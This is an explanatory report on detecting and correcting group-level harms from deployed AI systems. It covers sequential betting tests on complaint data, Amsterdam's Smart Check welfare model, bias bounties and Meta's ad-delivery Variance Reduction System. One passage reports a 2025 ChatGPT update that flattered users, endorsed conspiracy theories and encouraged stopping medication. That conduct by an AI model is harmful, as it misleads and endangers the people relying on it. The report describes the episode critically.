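A ratio of 1.75 means little after ten complaints, so the method needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough. Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried several and favour one that works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets, report after report, that the group's share of reports is above the limit βμ, where μ is the group's share of users. The test keeps a score, ω, which is the logarithm of the gambler's money, and updates it after each report:

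ω ← ω + ln(1 + λ(x − βμ))

x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the stake, which starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 1. The test raises the stake after a report from the group and lowers it after any other report, in steps that shrink as evidence builds up. It sets each stake before the next report arrives.

For example, if a group makes up 10% of users and β = 2, the limit is 20% of reports. At full stake, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can expect no profit. If 40% come from the group, the money typically grows by about 11% per report.

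If the money in a series of bets does not grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches ten times the starting sum is at most one in ten, however long the betting goes on. This follows from a theorem called Ville's inequality. An organisation that raises the alarm at that point therefore has a total false-alarm risk of at most 10%, even if staff check after every report, a guarantee that CUSUM does not offer.

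Testing many groups at once calls for a Bonferroni correction, which here means multiplying the target by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the money must reach 290 times the starting sum. Because the money compounds, this costs less than it seems to. In the example, it takes about 23 reports to reach the target for one group, 56 for 29 groups and 70 for 115 groups. (The real test would take somewhat longer, because it starts without a stake.)

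The size of the group matters far more. A group that makes up 1% of users and files 4% of reports is just as over-represented as the group in the example, but with 29 groups being tested, it would take about 715 reports to flag it instead of 56. Like the search methods for error rates, this method is slowest for small minorities.

The guarantee also assumes that reports arrive independently. An organised campaign would break that assumption, and Dai, Raji and colleagues raise the concern of "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with ratings.

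### Real vaccine reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first ran the test on records from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US national database of suspected side effects. They selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Later studies had established that young men faced the highest risk, and the researchers wanted to know whether the test would have flagged this group, and how soon.

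With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, when most of them had just become eligible for the vaccine or were about to. With β = 3, it flagged the same groups after 80 and 302 reports, respectively. Some of this speed was luck. In 100 random orderings of the reports, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports only about 80 times.

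The choice of β = 2 rests on the assumption that people the vaccine had not harmed would file reports at no more than twice the overall average rate, whatever their group. On that assumption, an alarm at β = 2 shows only that the group suffered some harm. The alarms at β = 3 are stronger evidence.

The test also had an advantage because the researchers chose in advance to check for myocarditis. In 2021, doctors had to notice the first cases themselves. A wider search would still be statistically workable. In the invented example, testing 1,000 possible side effects in each of 29 groups would raise the number of reports needed for the side effect in question from 56 to about 124. But vaccine reports name a medical condition, whereas people who complain about an AI system describe what happened in their own words, so someone has to decide which complaints concern the same problem before any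 test can count them.

### Simulated mortgage complaints

The second, harder experiment used 2019 records from three of the largest US mortgage lenders. The records came from data in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in approvals, even after accounting for applicants' finances. The researchers defined 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

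No applicant had complained, so the researchers simulated complaints in three ways. In the first, the share of refused applicants who complained fell in steps from 90% of those with healthy finances to 10% of those in the worst financial position. In the second, every refused applicant complained. The third reversed the first, so people with the weakest case were the most likely to complain. The table shows the average number of reports the betting test needed before its first alarm, with the flagged group's true relative risk in brackets.

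| β | Strongest cases complain most | Everyone refused complains | Weakest cases complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The 16,425 figure leaves out one run in a hundred that had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports. The wait grows steeply as β approaches the group's true ratio because it is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance between them. For a group whose true ratio is 2, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 cuts that distance from 0.8 to 0.2 and makes the wait about sixteen times as long. A lender that receives 50 complaints a month would collect 638 in just over a year and 16,425 in 27 years. Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and rerunning the test on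 the same reports with higher values, which does not invalidate the test.

The alarm came soonest when the complaints were least reliable. In that case, groups with many refused applicants in poor financial health filed a large share of the reports, whether or not the lender had treated them unfairly. In all three versions, at least one group exceeded the limit of 1.25 times the average number of reports per harmed person. The highest figures were 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average, respectively. An organisation that relied on the 1.25 limit would therefore have overstated what an alarm proved.

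The betting test still picked out groups that were much worse off than average. A faster test, whose guarantee is only approximate, did not always do so. When β was 1.6 and people with the weakest cases complained most, the faster test stopped after an average of 271 reports and flagged groups whose average risk was only 1.05 times the population's.

### Who stays silent

All of these experiments had reports to analyze, but some harmed people do not report because they do not know that a channel exists, and others because they expect nothing good to come of using it. If a group suffers twice the average harm but its members are half as likely as average to report it, its share of reports equals its share of users and the test will not flag it.

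Under-reporting is hard to measure because an area with few reports may simply have few problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) measures it for city services, where several people often report the same problem, such as a fallen tree. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the rate of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily local people report. If ten problems in a neighbourhood, each followed for 20 days after the first report, attract ten further reports in total, the rate is 10/200, or one report per problem every 20 days. Problems there therefore go unreported for about 20 days on average.

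Researchers analysed 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. They found that comparable hazardous trees went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less urgent damage to roots or pavements, the averages were 111 and 221 days. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others. Reports came sooner where residents had higher incomes and more degrees and where more of them were white, even after the researchers accounted for the type and severity of the problem. They also found large differences between neighbourhoods in Chicago, though some of the demographic patterns were different.

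Liu and colleagues also worked out how the city could narrow the gap between boroughs. The city resolved the most dangerous problems within 2 days in Manhattan but took up to 14 in Queens. Faster inspections and repairs could bring the slower boroughs level with Brooklyn. To match Manhattan, the city would also have to advertise the service or send inspectors to places that report little. The researchers did not test whether advertising works, and they warn that reporting habits depend partly on trust in government and may be hard to change. Advertising seems most likely to help people who have never heard of the service. For people who distrust it, sending inspectors is the better remedy because it does not depend on their reports.

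The duplicate-report method does not transfer to most AI decisions because it needs several independent witnesses. Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, and a refused loan is similarly private. A lender could instead proactively review a random sample of refusals in groups that rarely complain.

Existing channels for reporting AI flaws are hard to use, even for experts. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, so ordinary users are unlikely to know about them either. The team built a single form that can send one report to several developers and public databases, which removes some of the effort but does not tell a refused applicant that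 an AI system made the decision.

Some reporting systems do not depend on victims alone. Manufacturers and health professionals, for example, must report to VAERS. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a government setting up a reporting system for AI would have to decide who must report, as opposed to who may. Requiring hospitals to report their AI systems' failures could reveal cases involving patients who would never complain, if staff recognised the failures.

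### When users run the audit

Users sometimes investigate a system together without waiting for an official reporting form. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how this usually happens. Someone notices odd behaviour, others add examples, they test explanations together and, ideally, the operator fixes the problem. One of the paper's examples is Twitter's image-cropping tool, which many users suspected of racial bias in 2020. Twitter ran its own analysis and partly withdrew the tool.

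The result is less clear when the operator disputes the finding. In 2025 two women and two men posted identical content on LinkedIn at the same time. The Independent reported that the men's posts reached far more people, although the women had over 154,000 followers combined and the men about 9,400. Other women then changed the gender on their profiles to male. One saw her post views rise 399% in a week, but she had also used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile in a different style. Business Report (2025) describes a Black woman whose reach fell sharply when she posed as a white man, and other users who saw no meaningful change.

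LinkedIn replied that its systems do not use gender as a signal and that its tests of a number of the posts found no influence of gender on their distribution, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* Neither side's evidence is conclusive. People with dramatic results are more likely to post about them, and reach varies from week to week. But a ranking model that never receives a user's gender can still favour a writing style more common among men. A petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, asks for a formal way to report lost reach and for an independent audit, which could compare similar posts across far more accounts than volunteers can.

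Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected evidence more systematically in 2020 and 2021, when volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Dai, Raji and colleagues recount that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. The audit identified a harmed group that was not obvious beforehand. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. FairFare, a project that pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay records, had more effect by bypassing the companies. Drivers used its figures to organise, and the evidence led to legislation.

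OpenAI acted much faster in April 2025, when users complained that an update to ChatGPT flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. It withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that the response was quick partly because the failure affected all kinds of users and made entertaining posts. An undramatic fault that affects a small group has neither advantage. The update was also easy to undo, since OpenAI still had the previous version.

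### Paying people to find bias

A bias bounty offers outsiders money for finding bias in an AI system, much as software companies pay for reports of security holes. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for such programmes up to November 2024 and found only five, all American. Twitter was the only company to run one on its own tool. In 2021 it offered $7,000 in prizes and gave entrants a week to find bias in its image-cropping model. They reported biases well beyond race and gender, but Twitter had withdrawn part of the tool by then, so there was less to correct.

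In 2024, the US Department of Defense offered $24,000 for finding biases in a language model. The winner showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Kucenko and colleagues don't mention any later correction to the model. Other programmes asked entrants to work on datasets or build new models, so they provide little evidence about whether a bounty improves a system already in use.

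Prize rules can steer people away from small groups. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more users, and the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harm to groups such as trans people. In a different design, entrants submit a subgroup together with a model that serves it better, and an algorithm checks the improvement on data they have not seen. The algorithm then merges the new model into the old one without raising the error rate for the other groups already covered. In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated search did better than purely automated methods. The approach cannot fix bias that comes from missing or unrepresentative data.

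Most winners of the public contests had technical backgrounds, often in AI, although some contests required no coding. In *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), queer participants in a workshop welcomed bounties as a way to let more people search for harm, but noted that bounties require technical knowledge. They also worried about being exposed to hateful content and about outing themselves by taking part. Some wanted to question whether certain systems should exist at all, but a contest to find individual faults gives them no way to do that.

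## How can newly affected groups take part in monitoring?

Complaints and bounties only involve people who come forward. An organisation can also invite the people its system affects to help monitor it, but it must then decide whom to invite and how much say to give them. A stakeholder group is a set of people who use a system or are affected by its decisions, and who share an interest in how it behaves. The list of groups a team draws up before launch goes out of date as soon as the system reaches someone new.

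### Noticing that a new group exists

Some newly affected groups are easy to identify. When a company enters a new country or an agency uses a model for a new purpose, someone approves the change and can ask who will be affected for the first time. Language needs a separate check. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) point out in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that most test sets are in English and a handful of other major languages. A system can therefore pass every available test and still fail people who speak a regional variety of Spanish.

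Like complaint statistics, a rise in appeals from one district or age group is an ambiguous sign, because some people appeal more readily than others. Still, the staff who handle the appeals can often say what the new cases have in common.

Monitoring most easily overlooks people whom a model scores even though its training data contained nobody like them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, of the auditing organisation Eticas, describe a child-welfare model in a Latin American country that they are not allowed to name. It scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables and produces monthly priority lists for local childhood offices. The developers left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no recorded information about their parents, out of both training and testing, but the model still scores them. An error rate calculated on the test data therefore doesn't measure the model's errors on these children.

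The monitoring team can use two counts to find groups that were missing or rare in the training data. First, it applies each rule that removed training records to the live cases and counts how many the rule would remove. Second, it compares each subgroup's share of live cases with its share of training records. A subgroup that supplies 0.2% of training records and 4% of live cases is twenty times as common in use as in training. Both counts identify groups for which nobody has checked the model's performance, but neither measures whether the model serves them badly.

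Migrant children were harder to find because many had no national identification number and so were probably missing from the registries. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as it did foreign children. Someone who trusted the data might conclude that foreign children were safer. Comparing training data with live data cannot reveal people missing from both, so the organisation has to ask someone outside, such as a migrants' association or a school.

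The developers had also deliberately left out indigenous status. Indigenous children still received higher risk predictions than other children, but the omission meant that nobody could monitor the gap using the model's own variables. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so the families could not use its findings.

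Once a newly affected group has been found, the monitoring team still has to work out who can speak for it. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops in which educators in Hawai'i examined AI systems for harms. Their ability to recognise a harm depended on cultural knowledge, which differed between Native Hawaiian or long-resident educators and colleagues who had recently arrived from the mainland. A panel with one seat for "teachers" could easily fill it with someone who would miss the harm. The paper also warns against leaving most of the work to marginalised members of a community.

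### Advice, choice of measure, and the power to stop

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power citizens held. *Power to the People?* (2022) repeats her main criticism, that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) adapts her ladder to AI with four modes of participation, from consulting people to letting them own the decision.

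Consultation gives participants the least influence, because they advise and the organisation decides. To advise well, they need a plain account of what the system decides and which data it uses, early enough for their advice to matter. They also need pay for their time and a written reply to each objection. Companies rarely consult people who are not their customers. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who build AI systems. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or usability, and by then management had usually set the system's aims.

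Participants have more influence if they choose what the monitor measures and how large a gap requires action. Some users already set thresholds of a kind. Robot Laura, a Brazilian system, warns hospital staff that a patient may be deteriorating, and each hospital's medical team negotiates which vital-sign levels trigger an alert. When Eticas audited the system's records from one hospital, 67.9% of high-risk predictions were correct for men aged 18 to 39, compared with 39.3% for women of the same age. A medical team that sees only overall results could not take that gap into account. People who choose thresholds therefore need results for each group, preferably as numbers of people, and an analyst who will run the comparisons they request.

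The power to stop a system requires a legal basis. In Oakland, California, the city council may approve new surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission cannot veto a purchase, but the city cannot lawfully skip its review. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, compared Oakland with two places where participants had less power. They attribute the difference to four conditions:

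- The law provides for refusal before any particular consultation begins.
- The reviewing body is independent of the agency it reviews.
- The agency has to justify the system.
- The agency has to account for its use every year.

Even so, Oakland's commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested. To make much use of legal powers, people also need access to the records and enough time to read them.

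Paying participants can be inexpensive by the standards of such projects. Paying 15 people €30 an hour to spend six hours on each of ten meetings a year would cost €27,000, excluding support staff. That is less than the €35,000 Amsterdam paid the consultancy Deloitte for work on the project described next.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city disclosed the model and data on its results to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology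 Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to the city's project page at openresearch.amsterdam, staff explained the model's purpose, data and bias analysis to the council in late 2021. After deliberating among themselves, the members advised the city in March 2022 to stop. They argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. They also called the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

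The developers removed age and some other variables and carried on. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project.

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
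| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, and the fourth shows the reverse. The city chose to equalise the second, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had brought the share wrongly flagged to 14% in both groups, a blameless applicant would still have had a 26% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 35% chance if not. A panel of applicants might well have preferred the third measure, the risk that a blameless applicant is flagged.

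In the test, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each non-Western case with problems counts as five-sixths of a case, and each one without problems counts as one and a quarter, the weighted totals are 50 and 50. Swapping the two weights balances the Western cases in the same way, so nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the training data. Amsterdam's weights worked in this direction, and afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal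 shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

The developers did not try to correct the bias against men, and it remained. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still treat migrant women unfairly and that such biases would be hard to detect.

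Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes a model that passed its tests after some adjustment but failed in real use. Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Parents also fared worse, though the city had not checked for that.

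The model also sent more applications for investigation than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding those that merited it. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have meant fewer flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

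On its project page, the city says that the model appeared to outperform the old method, which is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' figures, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The second claim may be fair, because the 22% figure alone does not show how strong the evidence was. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would be 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

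De Zwart recommended ending the project in early November 2023. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing. At the end of the month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus Deloitte's fee. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose own bias against women and Dutch nationals it had measured but not corrected.

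### Approval for a choice already made

Critics say that organisations use participation to legitimise decisions they have already taken. Staff at commercial AI labs share the worry. One person interviewed for *Going public* (2023) recalled that the attitude to an earlier exercise was "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people." An interviewee in the survey by Kallina and colleagues described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

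Pandey and Saxena argue that objections can be lost even when an agency acts in good faith, because it records participation in categories fixed in advance, such as the number of meetings held or concerns about data security. A demand not to use the system at all has no category, so it is left out of the record or treated as one preference among many. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a model to score families for the risk of child maltreatment, reported six community meetings about it. The participants named in its process evaluation were professionals, such as caseworkers and a judge, and Pandey and Saxena found no mention of an affected family taking part in any of the official documents they read. In Detroit, residents spoke against police facial recognition at public hearings, but the city council extended the contract.

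Amsterdam fits this pattern closely. The city acted on the objection to particular variables, which its developers could easily handle, but did not follow the advice to stop. Yet the city says on its project page that citizen participation played "a crucial role".

Newly affected groups are especially likely to lack a say over a system's aim, because others chose it before they arrived. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of a US health algorithm that predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs. A better measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A panel that could comment only on the accuracy of the cost predictions would have missed this problem. A right of appeal doesn't seem to make up for having no say over the aim. The Max Planck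 Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that benefit recipients' trust in AI rose only slightly when researchers offered a hypothetical right of appeal, and that their basic opposition did not change.

Participation has nevertheless changed some systems. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes judging participation by whether the risks that participants raise lead to redesign, suspension or withdrawal. By that test, Amsterdam's council partly succeeded, since the developers removed variables in response to its advice. The shutdown is harder to credit to the council, because it came twenty months after the members asked for it and followed the city's own bias results. The members' opposition may still have made those results harder to ignore.

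The clearer successes involve outside pressure or legal force. Years of organising in Detroit led to a 2021 ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, although the police may bypass it in emergencies that they define. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups went to court over a facial recognition system meant to find fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. Civil rights groups in the United States reached an agreement with the lender Upstart for independent monitoring of its model.

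Pandey and Saxena say one public system held to account through participatory design, without outside legal authority, would refute their argument, and that they found none. Their three cases are all American, and official documents reveal little about what persuaded officials in private. Amsterdam suggests a practical compromise, though it is not the counterexample they ask for. After the May 2022 test revealed bias, the Smart Check team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct it. That condition achieved what the council's advice had not. A panel without a veto could negotiate a similar condition before the results arrive, specifying which groups to check and how large a gap would end the project.

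### What nobody has tested

Most of the evidence concerns systems that were still in development. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions. People mostly took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it. But the documentation does not prove that anyone influenced a decision, and many records lack an end date or independent confirmation. The records cannot show whether a panel remains useful after several years of monitoring.

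Amsterdam's experience is discouraging. Members of its Participation Council received a monthly allowance, but an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly, and the city abolished the council in January 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city planned a replacement and meanwhile consulted organisations that represent benefit recipients. The council no longer existed when the city's elected councillors confirmed the end of Smart Check in April.

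It is also unknown whether panels find harms earlier than statistics do. Two months before the May 2022 test, Amsterdam's council objected to the use of age, but its recorded objections did not identify women or Dutch nationals as the people the pilot would treat worse. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters that the group had always said the manual process was discriminatory. The city's measurements later found bias in that process too, but her account is weak evidence of early detection because it describes a general suspicion and was given years afterwards.

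An organisation could test this cheaply. Before each set of results arrives, the panel would write down which groups it expects the system to harm and why, while an analyst separately runs one of the subgroup searches. After a year or two, the organisation could check which method found each confirmed harm first. It would also have to count each method's false leads, because a panel that names enough groups will sometimes be right by chance.

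## How does a monitoring system turn a measured gap into a correction?

People in a harmed group benefit from monitoring only if someone corrects the system. YouTube, for example, never disclosed whether it had acted on what Mozilla's volunteers found. An organisation can avoid that outcome by deciding in advance who must act on a gap, how soon, and how to check that the correction worked.

### The parts of a monitoring loop

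Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose which patients a nurse should phone after surgery. At launch, the model misses 20% of later complications in men and 20% in women. The hospital first needs a baseline to compare later results with, and the launch gap of zero is a sensible one. Comparing each quarter with the previous one would be a mistake, because a gap that grew by one percentage point a quarter would always stay within a two-point limit on quarterly change, even as it reached eight points after two years.

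The hospital then sets a threshold, the gap at which it must act. Setting it before the results arrive makes an awkward result harder to explain away. Two thresholds may work better than one, for example a gap of five points to start an investigation and ten to start protecting patients immediately. Small groups often show large gaps by chance, so the hospital also needs a minimum number of cases, or a rule such as CUSUM that adds up evidence over several readings.

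Each alarm needs a named owner with the authority to change the model or switch it off, not just to report the problem to another department. Amsterdam's Smart Check ended only when an official senior to its project manager stopped it.

The owner also needs a deadline, which should be shorter when harm builds up faster. If 50 women a month have complications and the model now misses 30% of them instead of 20%, it misses five more women every month. If finding the cause of the gap takes three months, the model will miss 15 more women in that time.

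To find the cause of a gap, the team should start with the quickest checks. Late records from one clinic or a new diagnostic code can create an apparent gap even though the model works as well as before. If the records are sound, the team can look for faults in the data that reach the model, then for changes in the patients, and finally for a weakness in the model itself.

Patients need protection in the meantime. Nurses could phone every woman whose score falls just below the cut-off, or every patient just below it if the law forbids treating men and women differently. If the gap appeared after an update, the hospital could restore the earlier version, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

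The correction should then match the cause, whether that means repairing a data feed, recalibrating the model or retraining it.

The last step is to test the correction on data that played no part in making it. If a team tries twenty corrections on the same records and keeps the best one, its choice partly reflects luck. Amsterdam's reweighted model passed its tests and then failed on new applications. Alarms also tend to go off when chance has pushed the measured gap above its true size. If the true gap is 6 points and chance raises one quarter's reading to 10, the next quarter will show about 6 on average, even if nobody has corrected anything. The hospital should compare new readings with the average over several earlier quarters, not just with the reading that set off the alarm.

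The fresh check should also cover each group's own error rate. If the model began to miss 30% of complications in men as well, the gap would close, but no woman would be safer. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The best-documented attempt to run such a loop on a commercial system concerns housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. An advertiser can aim an ad at everyone in a city, but Meta's software decides which of them see it. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) recounts an experiment with job ads that all had the same targeting. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

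In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its delivery of housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act, and the two sides settled at once. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, but agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054 and build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The penalty was the legal maximum but trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the VRS was the more important term. In the Justice Department's announcement, a US attorney warned that the lawsuit would resume if Meta failed to show enough change.

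The system works through the auction that decides which ad a person sees. Each competing ad has a total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget, and Meta's software bids for them. If the software predicts that women are more likely than men to click on an ad for a flat, the ad will win more auctions to be shown to women, whatever the landlord intended.

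VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that can raise or lower it. In an invented example, an ad has a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02, so its total value is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, and it loses to a rival worth 0.13. A multiplier of 1.2 raises its total value to 0.14, and it wins. A machine-learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest measurement of the ad's audience and a numerical summary of the potential viewer that does not include the person's race or sex. According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), written by Meta's vice president of civil rights, Meta starts measuring once a large enough group has seen the ad and keeps correcting throughout the campaign.

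### How Meta measures the gap

The baseline is the eligible audience. It consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An impression is one display of an ad to one person. For a group g, such as women,

eligible ratio = impressions of all ads seen by eligible users in g ÷ impressions of all ads seen by all eligible users

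with both counts covering the past 30 days. The delivery ratio describes the housing ad itself:

delivery ratio = this ad's impressions in group g ÷ all of this ad's impressions

Variance, which here has a different meaning from the statistical term, is half the sum of the differences across groups:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each account for 50% of eligible impressions, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. To match the baseline, Meta would have to move 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression narrows two differences.

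Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and addresses using BISG. It calculates one variance for sex and another for race, using four categories (African American, Hispanic, white and other).

The baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women saw three times as many ads last month, the eligible ratios are 25% men and 75% women. An ad delivered in those proportions would have zero variance. The system can therefore correct a skew in one ad's delivery, but it doesn't correct for any imbalance in how much people use Facebook.

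A 10% limit also gives small groups little protection. If a racial group accounts for 8% of eligible impressions and Meta never shows it the ad, the race variance can be as low as 8%.

Separate checks for race and sex can also miss gaps that affect combinations of the two. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each account for a quarter of eligible impressions, and Meta divides an ad's impressions equally between Black men and white women. The variances for race and sex are both zero, although no Black woman has seen the ad. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) lists this among the system's failings, along with the lack of checks for disability and national origin.

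### Targets and deadlines

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that Meta and the government had agreed on targets, which extended court oversight to 27 June 2026. The targets apply to coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit over a four-month period. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count. The table gives the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from the 2023 and 2024 reports by Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

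| Variance limit | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and the results improved as the targets rose. Even so, about one in seven of these ads exceeded the 10% limit for race in mid-2024.

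The settlement contains most of the parts of a monitoring loop.

| Part | What the settlement provides |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The eligible audience, weighted by ads seen in the past 30 days |
| Threshold | The coverage targets |
| Owner | Meta as a company |
| Deadline | A compliance report every four months |
| Diagnosis | After a miss, Meta must explain the likely cause, with up to 30 extra days if it needs them |
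| Interim protection | None in the clause on missed targets |
| Correction | Meta must describe steps that will meet the targets in the next period |
| Fresh check | The reviewer verifies the next period's figures |

VRS changes an ad's delivery within hours, but the legal process is slow. The government could start the dispute procedure only after two misses in a row, and then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court. Guidehouse's reports came out about two months after each period ended. If Meta had started missing its targets in May 2024, the second report of a miss would have arrived around the end of February 2025, and the case could have reached a judge at the end of April. By then, housing ads would have run for a year without meeting the standard.

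### What the outside reviewer could verify

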